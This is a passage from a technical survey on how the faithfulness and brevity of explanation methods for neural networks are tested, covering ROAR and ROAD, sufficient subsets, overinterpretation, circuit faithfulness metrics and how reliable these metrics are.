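Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested whether the pattern of removed pixels reveals an image's class. They trained a network only on masks that show which pixels an attribution selected, but not their colours. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for full photographs.

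They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the altered image.

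Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background, and a good attribution covers the object exactly. If the tester removes the object and fills the hole with grey, the position of the grey patch gives the answer. The terms are 0 + 1 − 0, so the altered image still contains the full bit of class information. Accuracy stays perfect, and under ROAR the attribution would appear worthless. If the tester fills the hole undetectably, the terms are 0 + 1 − 1 and accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

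The remedy is therefore a filler that is hard to detect. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations have to be solved together. The researchers also add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the filled pixels by the formula. A detector network found pixels filled with the average colour almost without error but had much more trouble with pixels filled this way.

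They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. When the average colour replaced the removed pixels, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01. The new filler raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips it and took 33 seconds for one attribution method, while ROAR took 3,903.

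ROAD scores the original network, so it avoids the objection that the tester has replaced the model. But like the fillers in the previous section, it can let neighbouring pixels restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove. Leakage also probably does not explain all the earlier inconsistency. The two orders of removal had a correlation of only 0.01 with the average colour and no retraining, and a network that never trained on masked images could not have learned what the masks mean.

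Another effect of shape persists in both tests. In a 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds and retrained the model. With half of each image gone, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a model, so a method can gain a large advantage on ROAR just by producing compact regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results.

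Song and colleagues also smoothed existing attribution maps with a Gaussian blur. This improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it can suppress noise, and a less noisy ranking may actually be better. These improvements are therefore weaker evidence against the tests than the random rectangles. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly smoothed its own method's maps, which brought their ROAR result on CIFAR-10 level with Grad-CAM's.

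### Training one model to accept gaps

ROAR trains a new network for each attribution method and each level of removal. The alternative is to train a single model on inputs with random gaps and use it for every method and level. These gaps do not depend on the class, so the model cannot learn to infer the class from their shape.

Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on both complete and incomplete texts. They paired each training text with a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, and gave the copy the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. It also made the models much less sensitive to missing words and nearly eliminated the differences between removal rules.

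It also changed the explanations' scores. The table shows sufficiency gaps, in percentage points, on the SNLI dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Best of many random rationales | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, did better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the model trained with gaps. As the last row shows, trying random sets of words was enough to find rationales that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues infer that it is easier to find words that push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar.

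Comprehensiveness usually fell as well. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the score for the best random rationales fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Unfamiliar inputs may have inflated the earlier figure, but the training could also have changed what the model relies on. A classifier trained on inputs with most of their words missing learns to use whatever is left, so it depends less on any particular word. The scores are valid for this classifier, but they do not establish how faithful the explanations of the ordinary one were.

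Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the adapted model itself, which they call a "faithfulness measurable" model, to avoid the mismatch. When fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, they leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of each text in the other half. On 16 datasets, this did not lower ordinary performance. Without this masking during fine-tuning, a classifier given a fully masked text did worse than one that always guesses the most common class.

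Masking words according to an attribution can produce inputs unlike the randomly masked texts used in training. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a statistical check that compares the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. After the new fine-tuning, the check found almost no sign of unfamiliar inputs, whichever attribution they used to select the words. The check can miss such inputs, so this result does not prove that there were none.

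One way to test an attribution method is to mask the top-ranked words, recompute the attribution, mask more words, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from random masking. A method scores 100% if it immediately lowers accuracy to the level on fully masked text. On short film reviews, ranking words by leaving out one at a time scored 171%, integrated gradients scored 106%, and the absolute values of integrated gradients scored 45%. Scores can exceed 100% because removing all the words that support an answer leaves those that oppose it, and the classifier may then switch to the opposite label.

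It is unsurprising that leaving out one word at a time does well, since that method and the test use the same mask. Madsen and colleagues also claim that their training makes explanations more faithful, but they do not directly compare their model with an ordinary one, for which they consider the test invalid. Like recursive ROAR, the test evaluates a series of recomputed attributions. Their experiments and those of Hase and colleagues used small BERT-family text classifiers. Madsen and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work because such models usually have no mask token.

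In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) limit the size of the gaps instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features missing. In the test, they remove a random part of the rationale, but never more than a fraction $\beta$ of the whole input. Suppose an image has 100 patches, the rationale contains 40, and the tester plans to remove half of those. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tester can remove only 10 patches rather than 20. The measure is the average loss of accuracy over random choices of the 10 patches. For a second measure, they remove patches from outside the rationale in the same way.

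To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded an attribution method in stages with random changes, so that they knew the correct order of the versions in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did for images, time series and text. This result depends on the assumption that the original method was faithful and that each stage made it less so. The limit on removal can also hide a feature's importance. If 40 patches show the same object, removing 10 may not change the output, even though the model relies on the object. The scores describe the fine-tuned copy, so their relevance to the original model depends on how similar the two are.

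### One missing patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the change to the input as small as possible. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. They then blank out each patch of a test image on its own and record how far the logit of the correct class drops. Their in-domain single deletion score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, averaged over all test images.

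With four patches, the drops might be 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the attributions 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. The attributions put the second and third patches in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A perfect order would give 1, and a random order would give 0 on average.

Hesse and colleagues measured how much the fine-tuned network differed from the original. Fine-tuning changed the ResNet50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the ResNet50 and a VGG16. Accuracy on complete images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When they blanked out the patch whose removal did the most damage, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% after.

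The results of this test hardly depend on the filler, unlike those of most deletion tests. The ranking of methods with blank patches had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for blur. The model's familiarity with the filler may be only part of the reason, because a single patch also changes far less of the image than a full deletion curve does. The rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, but fine-tuning put integrated gradients at the top in place of the class activation maps.

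The best general-purpose method on the ResNet50, integrated gradients with a modified baseline, scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network built to be explainable, scored 0.797. A test that removes single patches suits BagNet especially well because the network classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions. The effect of removing one patch is therefore close to that patch's share of the sum.

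Hesse and colleagues also found that ignoring the sign of attributions made the better methods worse, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring them helped. The amount of missing content may explain the difference, because a sign may be reliable for small changes to an input but lose its meaning once most of the input is gone. In an ordinary deletion test with one fixed attribution, unsigned values did better. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the attribution after every step, signed values from integrated gradients were among the best. Signed integrated gradients also did better in the recomputed test by Madsen and colleagues.

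The score cannot detect errors within a patch, and with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. It also ignores combinations of patches. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, as with "superb" and "moving", an attribution scores better if it gives neither any credit.

### Tests with known answers

Some researchers make the data themselves so that they know which features matter. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial examples with 16 features, only four of which determined the label. To simulate the worst possible explanation, they ranked the other 12 as the most important. In a deletion test on a fitted linear model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only ROAR showed the ranking to be bad.

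However, their formula also adds a shared noise term to all 16 features, which changes what the result means. Consider a signal $s$, noise $n$, and two features, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. The second feature contains no information about $s$ on its own, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. The linear model in the experiment uses the 12 features in the same way, so the deletion test correctly showed that it depended on them. ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them, because the other four features contain the noise in different proportions and can be combined to cancel it. The experiment's known answer identified which features were informative in the data, but the question was which features the model used.

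Another approach is to plant a shortcut in real data, such as a special word that always accompanies one label, and check whether the attribution method identifies it. Madsen and colleagues report that Bastings and colleagues (2022) did this and found that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task. This limits the approach, since a method that identifies a planted word in one classifier may still fail on the classifier someone wants to explain.

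FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic bird images, allows a more direct check. The tester can delete a whole body part from a bird and measure the effect on the network, so the result depends on the network's behaviour as well as the design of the images. Hesse and colleagues count it among the tests in which the altered images match the training data and the holes do not reveal the class. They compared its ranking of attribution methods with their own for ImageNet. Integrated gradients ranked first in both, but with a black baseline on the synthetic birds and a different baseline on the photographs.

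## How short an explanation can be and stay faithful

An explanation that names every feature of the input has a sufficiency gap of zero, because the rationale is the full input, but it tells the reader nothing. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for measuring an explanation's size as well as its faithfulness in *BAGEL*, a set of tests for explanations of networks that process graphs.

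### Measures of brevity

The obvious way to measure the length of a rationale is to count its features. Counting doesn't work for a full attribution, which usually gives every feature a nonzero value. It can still be easy to take in if a few values dominate, so other measures are based on how concentrated the values are.

The most common of these is entropy. One takes the size of each attribution as a share of the total, $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, and computes

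$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the attribution, and reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ if all $n$ features have equal shares. In the four-feature model from the section on deletion tests, the contributions were 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their entropy is 1.14 nats (units of natural logarithm), against 1.39 for four equal shares. A rationale of $k$ equally weighted features has an entropy of $\ln k$. Rathee and colleagues adopted the formula because it works for such rationales as well as for attributions.

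The Gini index, which economists use to describe inequality of incomes, runs the other way. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{(i)}\,\frac{n - i + \tfrac12}{n}$$

It is 0 for equal shares and $1 - 1/n$ if one feature has everything.

Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features the tester must keep for the loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. The next table gives all these measures for three attributions of the four-feature model, with a tolerance of 0.2.

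| Attribution | Non-zero features | Entropy (low is brief) | Gini index (high is brief) | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 4 | 1.14 | 0.375 | 2 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.675 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 2 to 4, depending on how ties are broken |

The second attribution looks much simpler than the first by entropy and the Gini index, but only because it exaggerates the first feature's importance. Neither measure involves running the model. Effective complexity does, and it is the same for both attributions because they rank the features in the same order.

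The first attribution's Gini index and symmetric relevance gain are both 0.375. Blücher and colleagues proposed this gain, the difference between the two areas, as a test of faithfulness. The two values are equal because, in an additive model with positive contributions, both come from the same cumulative sums. The correct ranking therefore gets a higher gain when the model relies on few features than when it relies on many.

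Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands of its reader, but they find that the formulas in use all measure some form of size. Explanations of the same size can take different amounts of effort to read. A reader sees a block of fifty neighbouring pixels as one spot but has to look at fifty scattered pixels separately, and every measure above treats the two cases alike.

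### Size against retained score

A longer explanation can usually keep more of the score, so it helps to plot the score kept against the number of features. The frontier on this plot is the highest score that any set of each size can keep. In the four-feature model, it is the insertion curve for the correct ranking. A rationale made of the second and third features falls below the frontier because it keeps only 0.45, while the first feature alone keeps 0.5. The choice between two explanations on the frontier cannot be settled from the data alone, and someone has to judge, for example, whether keeping another 0.15 of the score justifies adding a third feature.

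Nauta and colleagues cite a proposal by Gilpin and colleagues to judge explanation methods by their behavior along the whole curve from the most interpretable explanation to the most complete. An insertion curve is one way to do this, because it shows the score that a ranking keeps at every explanation length. The area under the curve discards most of this information. The two invented rankings in the table have the same insertion area, 0.625.

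| Ranking | 0 features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The first ranking is better if the explanation can include only one feature, but the second is better if it can include two. The area under the curve also gives most of its weight to explanations too long for anyone to use. For an image of 50,176 pixels, half of the curve covers explanations with more than 25,000 pixels. Most readers would find the retained score at two or three short lengths more useful than the area.

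### Smallest regions

Other methods fix the score in advance and look for the smallest explanation that reaches it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two such explanations. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

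Dabkowski and Gal's example is a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows only part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident in "seal" from that region alone, although they think a person would struggle to recognise it. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for every seal. The sufficient part can also be larger than the destroying part. In "The film is not bad", two words are needed to keep the verdict of the classifier described earlier, but removing either of them destroys it.

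Searching for a small region creates a risk that a fixed ranking doesn't, because the search can exploit the mask itself. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a cat so slightly that people can barely notice, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. They therefore penalise jagged masks and vary the filler at random while training the network that draws them. For evaluation they avoid masks altogether. They cut out the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size, and compute

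$$s = \ln(\max(a, 0.05)) - \ln(p)$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. Low values are good. Here are three made-up cases:

| Rectangle | $a$ | $p$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 0.90 | −1.28 |
| A tenth | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.61 |

The formula rightly gives the whole image a poor score, but it gives the best score to the smallest rectangle, on which the classifier is only 50% confident. Because the formula takes logarithms of both area and probability, halving the area makes up for halving the probability. Nothing about the classifier or its users shows that this is the right trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. Any single score that combines the two has some such trade-off built in.

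### Sufficient subsets and minimal deletions

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, set a threshold for the score and look for sufficient input subsets. Each subset must reach the threshold when all other features are replaced by their averages, and must not contain a smaller subset that also reaches it. The search continues until the features not in any subset can no longer reach the threshold together.

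Trying every subset is impossible for inputs of realistic size, so they work backward:

1. Start with the full input and remove the feature whose loss lowers the score least.
2. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order of removal.
3. Restore features in reverse order, last removed first, until the score reaches the threshold. These features are the first subset.
4. Remove that subset for good and repeat the search on the rest, until the rest falls short of the threshold.

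Either adjective in the review "A superb and moving film" was enough for the verdict, so with a threshold of 0.8 the method returns two subsets, "superb" and "moving". For "The film is not bad", it returns one subset containing both "not" and "bad". Shapley values could not distinguish these two cases.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues compared their subsets with rationales from integrated gradients, LIME and one-at-a-time removal, using a network that rates the aroma described in beer reviews. At the same length, the other methods' rationales often fell far short of the threshold, and they had to be considerably longer to reach it. This is unsurprising because only their own method searches for short sufficient sets, but the two comparisons together show that its advantage does not depend on one choice of length.

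Another measure of brevity is the fewest features whose removal changes the predicted class. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) measured this minimal deletion set for three methods on two ImageNet classifiers, removing pixels by setting them to zero. On ResNet50, they had to remove 24% of the image with RISE's ranking, 31% with integrated gradients and 17% with their own method, Ra-NEM. On ConvNeXt, a newer network, the shares were 44%, 53% and 21%. These figures are upper limits, because a smaller set that follows none of the rankings may also change the class.

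### Randomising the rest

As in the deletion tests, the result for a subset of features depends on the values used to fill in the rest. Rathee and colleagues use a measure based on rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. They keep the rationale fixed and fill in all other features with values drawn at random from the dataset. The rationale's fidelity is the share of these random fillings that leave the predicted class unchanged.

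For "A superb and moving film", the rationale "superb" has a fidelity of 1 because the classifier predicts "positive" whatever the other words are. For "The film is not bad", the rationale "not" preserves the prediction only when the random filling includes "bad". If 2% of fillings do, the fidelity is 0.02. A method can look for the smallest rationale with a fidelity of at least, say, 0.95.

Averaging over many fillings makes the result depend less on any one of them. Values taken from the data can each be realistic and still form an unrealistic combination, so Rathee and colleagues overstate when they say that using such values keeps the altered inputs in the same distribution as the originals.

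### Counting the changes that reverse a decision

For tables with few columns, the smallest set can be found exactly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, define a sparse explanation value, or SEV, for decisions such as refusing a loan. They compare the applicant with a reference, for example a typical member of the population, who gets the opposite decision. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that one must give to the reference to turn its decision into the applicant's. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of reference values that one must give to the applicant to reverse the applicant's decision. Their example has three features:

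| Profile | Housing | Loan amount | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | mortgage | 5,000–10,000 | bachelor's degree | low |
| Applicant | renting | over 10,000 | high school | high |
| Reference with one change | mortgage | over 10,000 | bachelor's degree | high |
| Applicant with two changes | mortgage | 5,000–10,000 | high school | low |

Here SEV⁺ is 1 and SEV⁻ is 2. "The loan is over 10,000" is a complete explanation in the sense of SEV⁺, since that fact alone makes the reference profile high-risk. But an applicant who read it and asked for a smaller loan would be refused again, because the other two facts would still be enough. As with the credit notices discussed earlier, the shorter explanation is accurate but a poor guide to what to change.

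The SEV search tries each change on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on. With 20 features and at most three changes, it needs no more than 1,350 runs of the model. An image of 50,176 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, so SEV suits tabular data, for which Sun, Chen and colleagues recommend it.

A restricted version of SEV⁻ leaves out features the applicant cannot change, such as age. This makes the advice more practical, but it can hide the model's reliance on age, which a regulator would want to know about. A lender that used only the restricted version could give short, true explanations that never mentioned the most important factor.

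Sun, Chen and colleagues report that many ordinary models, including large ones, already have low SEVs. They also train models to have lower SEVs, and say this doesn't reduce accuracy. This training improves the frontier itself, whereas a better explanation method can only get closer to it.

### One ranking may not serve every length

Showing readers a ranked list suggests that they can stop wherever they like and have the best explanation of that length. This need not be true. Suppose a model uses three features and gives these scores, with 0 when all three are missing:

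| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can have both the best feature first and the best pair in its top two places. The order A, B, C has an insertion area of 0.60, while B, C, A has 0.63. Choosing by area therefore favours B, C, A, and a reader who looks only at the top feature sees B instead of A.

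According to Møller and colleagues, the ranking with the highest insertion area gives the best set of features at every length exactly when the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n + 1$. Additive models with positive contributions satisfy this condition. Carter, Mueller and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose score rises with a weighted sum of the features, where the best subset of each size consists of the largest terms in the sum.

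Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but they argue that anyone who prints a single heat map assumes it anyway, since the alternative is a different map for every length. They trained their method, Ra-NEM, to raise the insertion area directly. Each training step uses a new random length, so the ranking Ra-NEM learns is a compromise between lengths. Ra-NEM had the best insertion area minus deletion area when averaged over four image classifiers, although it came fifth on one of them, VGG16.

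The three-feature example also shows that the first subset found by backward selection may not be the smallest one that reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the search removes A first, because B and C together still score 0.9, and it returns B and C as its first subset. This subset is minimal in the sense that Carter, Mueller and colleagues guarantee, since B and C each score only 0.5 alone and neither can be dropped. However, A alone scores 0.6, which is enough to reach the threshold with one feature. The method returns A as its second subset, which is a good reason to look at the whole collection instead of just the first subset.

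### Short explanations that mean nothing to people

Searches for the shortest sufficient explanation often produce nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text while the model's prediction stayed the same. For a model answering questions about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

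They applied this to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about a picture (VQA). The shortened texts averaged about two words. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model got right and asked one group of people to do the task with the original texts and another with the shortened ones. Other workers compared each shortened text with the same number of random words and picked the better one. The table shows the results as percentages.

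| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shortened | Preferred shortened text to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

For SQuAD, the accuracy figures measure how much the given answer overlaps with the correct one. People mostly could not do the task from the words that were enough for the model, and they hardly preferred those words to random ones, except on VQA.

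Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient subsets in CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, were enough for 99% confidence. Networks were slightly more confident on the best 5% of pixels than on the full image. Four people who tried to classify such images could not make out anything meaningful in them. Carter, Jain and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence in a pattern that contains nothing recognisable.

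### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model. In one example, they remove words one at a time from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which is asked about a paragraph that says where each of two teams practised. The first word removed is "Broncos". Nobody can answer the question without it, yet the model's confidence stays at about 0.9. A low attribution value for "Broncos" would therefore be correct, even though it would look absurd to a reader.

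They tested this diagnosis by training the models further to be uncertain about shortened texts, then running the same search. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same. The average length at which the search stopped rose from 2.3 words to 5.0 on SQuAD, from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA. So part of the nonsense came from models that had never learned to be unsure about fragments, but the search still shortened texts to fewer than three words on average on SNLI and VQA.

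Carter, Jain and colleagues trace the fault further back, to the data. They trained new classifiers on images that contained only the selected 5% of pixels. On test images reduced in the same way, these classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones are on full images. They conclude that the patterns are real regularities of the dataset, which a network can learn and use on new images. If they are right, the explanation is working as it should when it reveals a weakness that test accuracy hides, such as the reliance of a cancer classifier they mention on rulers in photographs of skin.

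However, an existing network selected the pixels in this experiment, and it selected them for the class it had predicted. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal the class even if the pixels themselves do not, just as the shape of the holes did in the retraining tests of the previous section. Another result from Carter, Jain and colleagues fits this reading. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on the same subsets. Two other kinds of network did about as badly. They take this to mean that the dataset contains many different patterns and each network learns its own. It could equally mean that the search finds combinations that happen to get a strong response from one particular network, as the random word searches by Hase and colleagues did.

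In both studies, the researchers ran the model and confirmed that the features were enough for this model. That doesn't show that the model relied on those features when it had the whole input, because a word's importance can change completely as the words around it are removed. In another question from Feng and colleagues, "advertisement" was the most important word after one removal and the least important after the next. The words left after many removals can therefore be a poor guide to how the model made its original decision.

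Short sufficient subsets can be meaningful. Carter, Mueller and colleagues applied backward selection to 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the short sequences that many of these proteins recognise, and the subsets matched them better than the rationales of any other method in the comparison. Essentially the same search produced nonsense on photographs, which suggests that the search alone is not to blame and that it gives sensible results when the network has learned a compact pattern and has few other cues to use.

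Carter, Jain and colleagues also found that wrong predictions often rested on smaller subsets of pixels than correct ones. An unusually short sufficient explanation may therefore be a sign that the prediction is wrong, whether or not its pixels are meaningful. Averaging several networks, or training with random parts of the input missing, made the subsets somewhat more meaningful.

### Comparing explanations of unequal length

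A method that names more words will usually keep more of the model's score, so comparing methods by their "top three items" is unfair if the items differ in size. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, encountered this problem with explanations of models that compare two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. Some methods score single tokens, while others score pairs of tokens, one from each text, or pairs of longer phrases, so the top item may contain one token, two tokens or perhaps six.

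They correct for this by having the test remove or keep the same number of different tokens for every method. For each input, they count the tokens in the top $k$ phrase pairs, then go down each of the other rankings until it has supplied the same number. If the best phrase pair covers six tokens, the single-token method gets its top six. The chance baseline is a random selection of the average size.

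The comparison covered 12 combinations of dataset, model and underlying attribution method. On comprehensiveness, single tokens did best in seven and token pairs in five. On sufficiency, phrase pairs did best in seven and single tokens in three. This makes sense because a phrase includes neighbouring words whose removal has little extra effect, but which help the model when it has nothing else to read. However, phrase pairs had trouble beating random tokens on the fact-checking dataset, which makes their lead on sufficiency less impressive.

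Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein similarly compute entropy over the same number of items from each ranking, because longer lists have a higher maximum. They found phrase pairs and single tokens about equally simple, and token pairs more complex. But equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal effort for the reader, because six words scattered across a text are harder to make sense of than a six-word phrase.

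### Whether readers do best with the shortest rationale

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested the common assumption that shorter rationales are easier to understand. It used film reviews and a classifier called LimitedInk, which selects a rationale of whatever length the researchers set. Participants saw only the rationale and guessed the classifier's prediction. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Their accuracy improved as the rationales got longer and began to level off at about 40% of the text.

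The two-point difference is too small to show that the shortest rationales mislead people, but it shows that they helped no more than random words, even though the classifier had picked them as the most informative part of the review. A 40% rationale is also not very short, since it would contain 120 words of a 300-word review. The result covers only one task and one kind of text, and readers who can see the full review may need fewer highlighted words than readers who see only the rationale.

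### Circuits inside language models

The same trade-off appears when researchers explain a language model by its internal components instead of its input. A circuit is a subset of these components, such as attention heads or the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those components' outputs with something uninformative. If $m$ is the score on the task, the usual measure is

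$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and it is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing. The faithfulness is then 0.75. A circuit that contains the whole model scores 1, so here too the figure has to come with a size. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) accordingly plot faithfulness against the size of the circuit.

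The choice of ablation matters as much as the choice of filler does for images. Setting a component's output to zero removes all of it, including any constant part that later components may depend on. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to the input. If zeroing lowered the circuit's score in the example from 3 to 1 and left the empty circuit's score at 0, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 0.25. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that published faithfulness results depend on such choices. A statement that a circuit of a certain size explains 90% of a model's behaviour is therefore incomplete without the ablation method. Circuit sizes are also hard to compare unless they count the same kind of component, since one attention head can have hundreds of connections.

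## When a good score is not evidence of a good explanation

A method can get the best result on a test without giving the best explanations. The result may be unstable, so that another sample of images would put a different method first. Other metrics of the same property may rank the methods differently. Or someone may have optimised the method for the metric in a way that has little to do with how the model works. These problems are separate, so even a metric that gives consistent results may be easy to game.

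### Stability and agreement

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by seeing whether different raters, or different questions about the same trait, lead to the same result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied such checks to metrics for heat maps. Each image can serve as a rater that ranks the attribution methods. Suppose method A has deletion areas of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.33 on three images, and method B has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where lower is better. A has the better average, 0.25 against 0.33, but B is better on two of the three images, and a new sample of images could easily reverse the order of the averages.

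Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable and inconsistent, which makes rankings based on them hard to trust. Møller and colleagues cite them as finding that the results depend on the filler, the number of steps and the order of removal. Rankings may also differ between images because one method is better for some images and worse for others. A single overall ranking would then be misleading even if the measurements were perfect.

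Agreement and disagreement between metrics are also hard to interpret. Deletion and insertion can disagree even when both work correctly, because a feature can be necessary without being sufficient. Two metrics can also agree because they share a flaw, such as favouring compact regions. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics and found that some gave highly correlated results. They included dummy explanations, such as random maps, because a metric that ranks a random map above most real methods is suspect even if it agrees closely with other metrics.

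Dummies can inflate a measure of agreement between metrics. Nine methods and three dummies form 66 pairs, of which 30 involve a dummy. If two metrics order those 30 pairs the same way but agree on only half of the other 36, Kendall's τ is 30/66, or 0.45. That looks like moderate agreement, although the metrics agree about the real methods no better than chance. It is safer to compute τ for the real methods alone and report separately where the dummies rank.

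Testing a random ordering shows how much of a result would come from any damage to the input. A deletion area of 0.35 would be good in the four-feature model used earlier, where a random ranking averages 0.5, but in the breast-scan experiment with a black filler it was no better than random.

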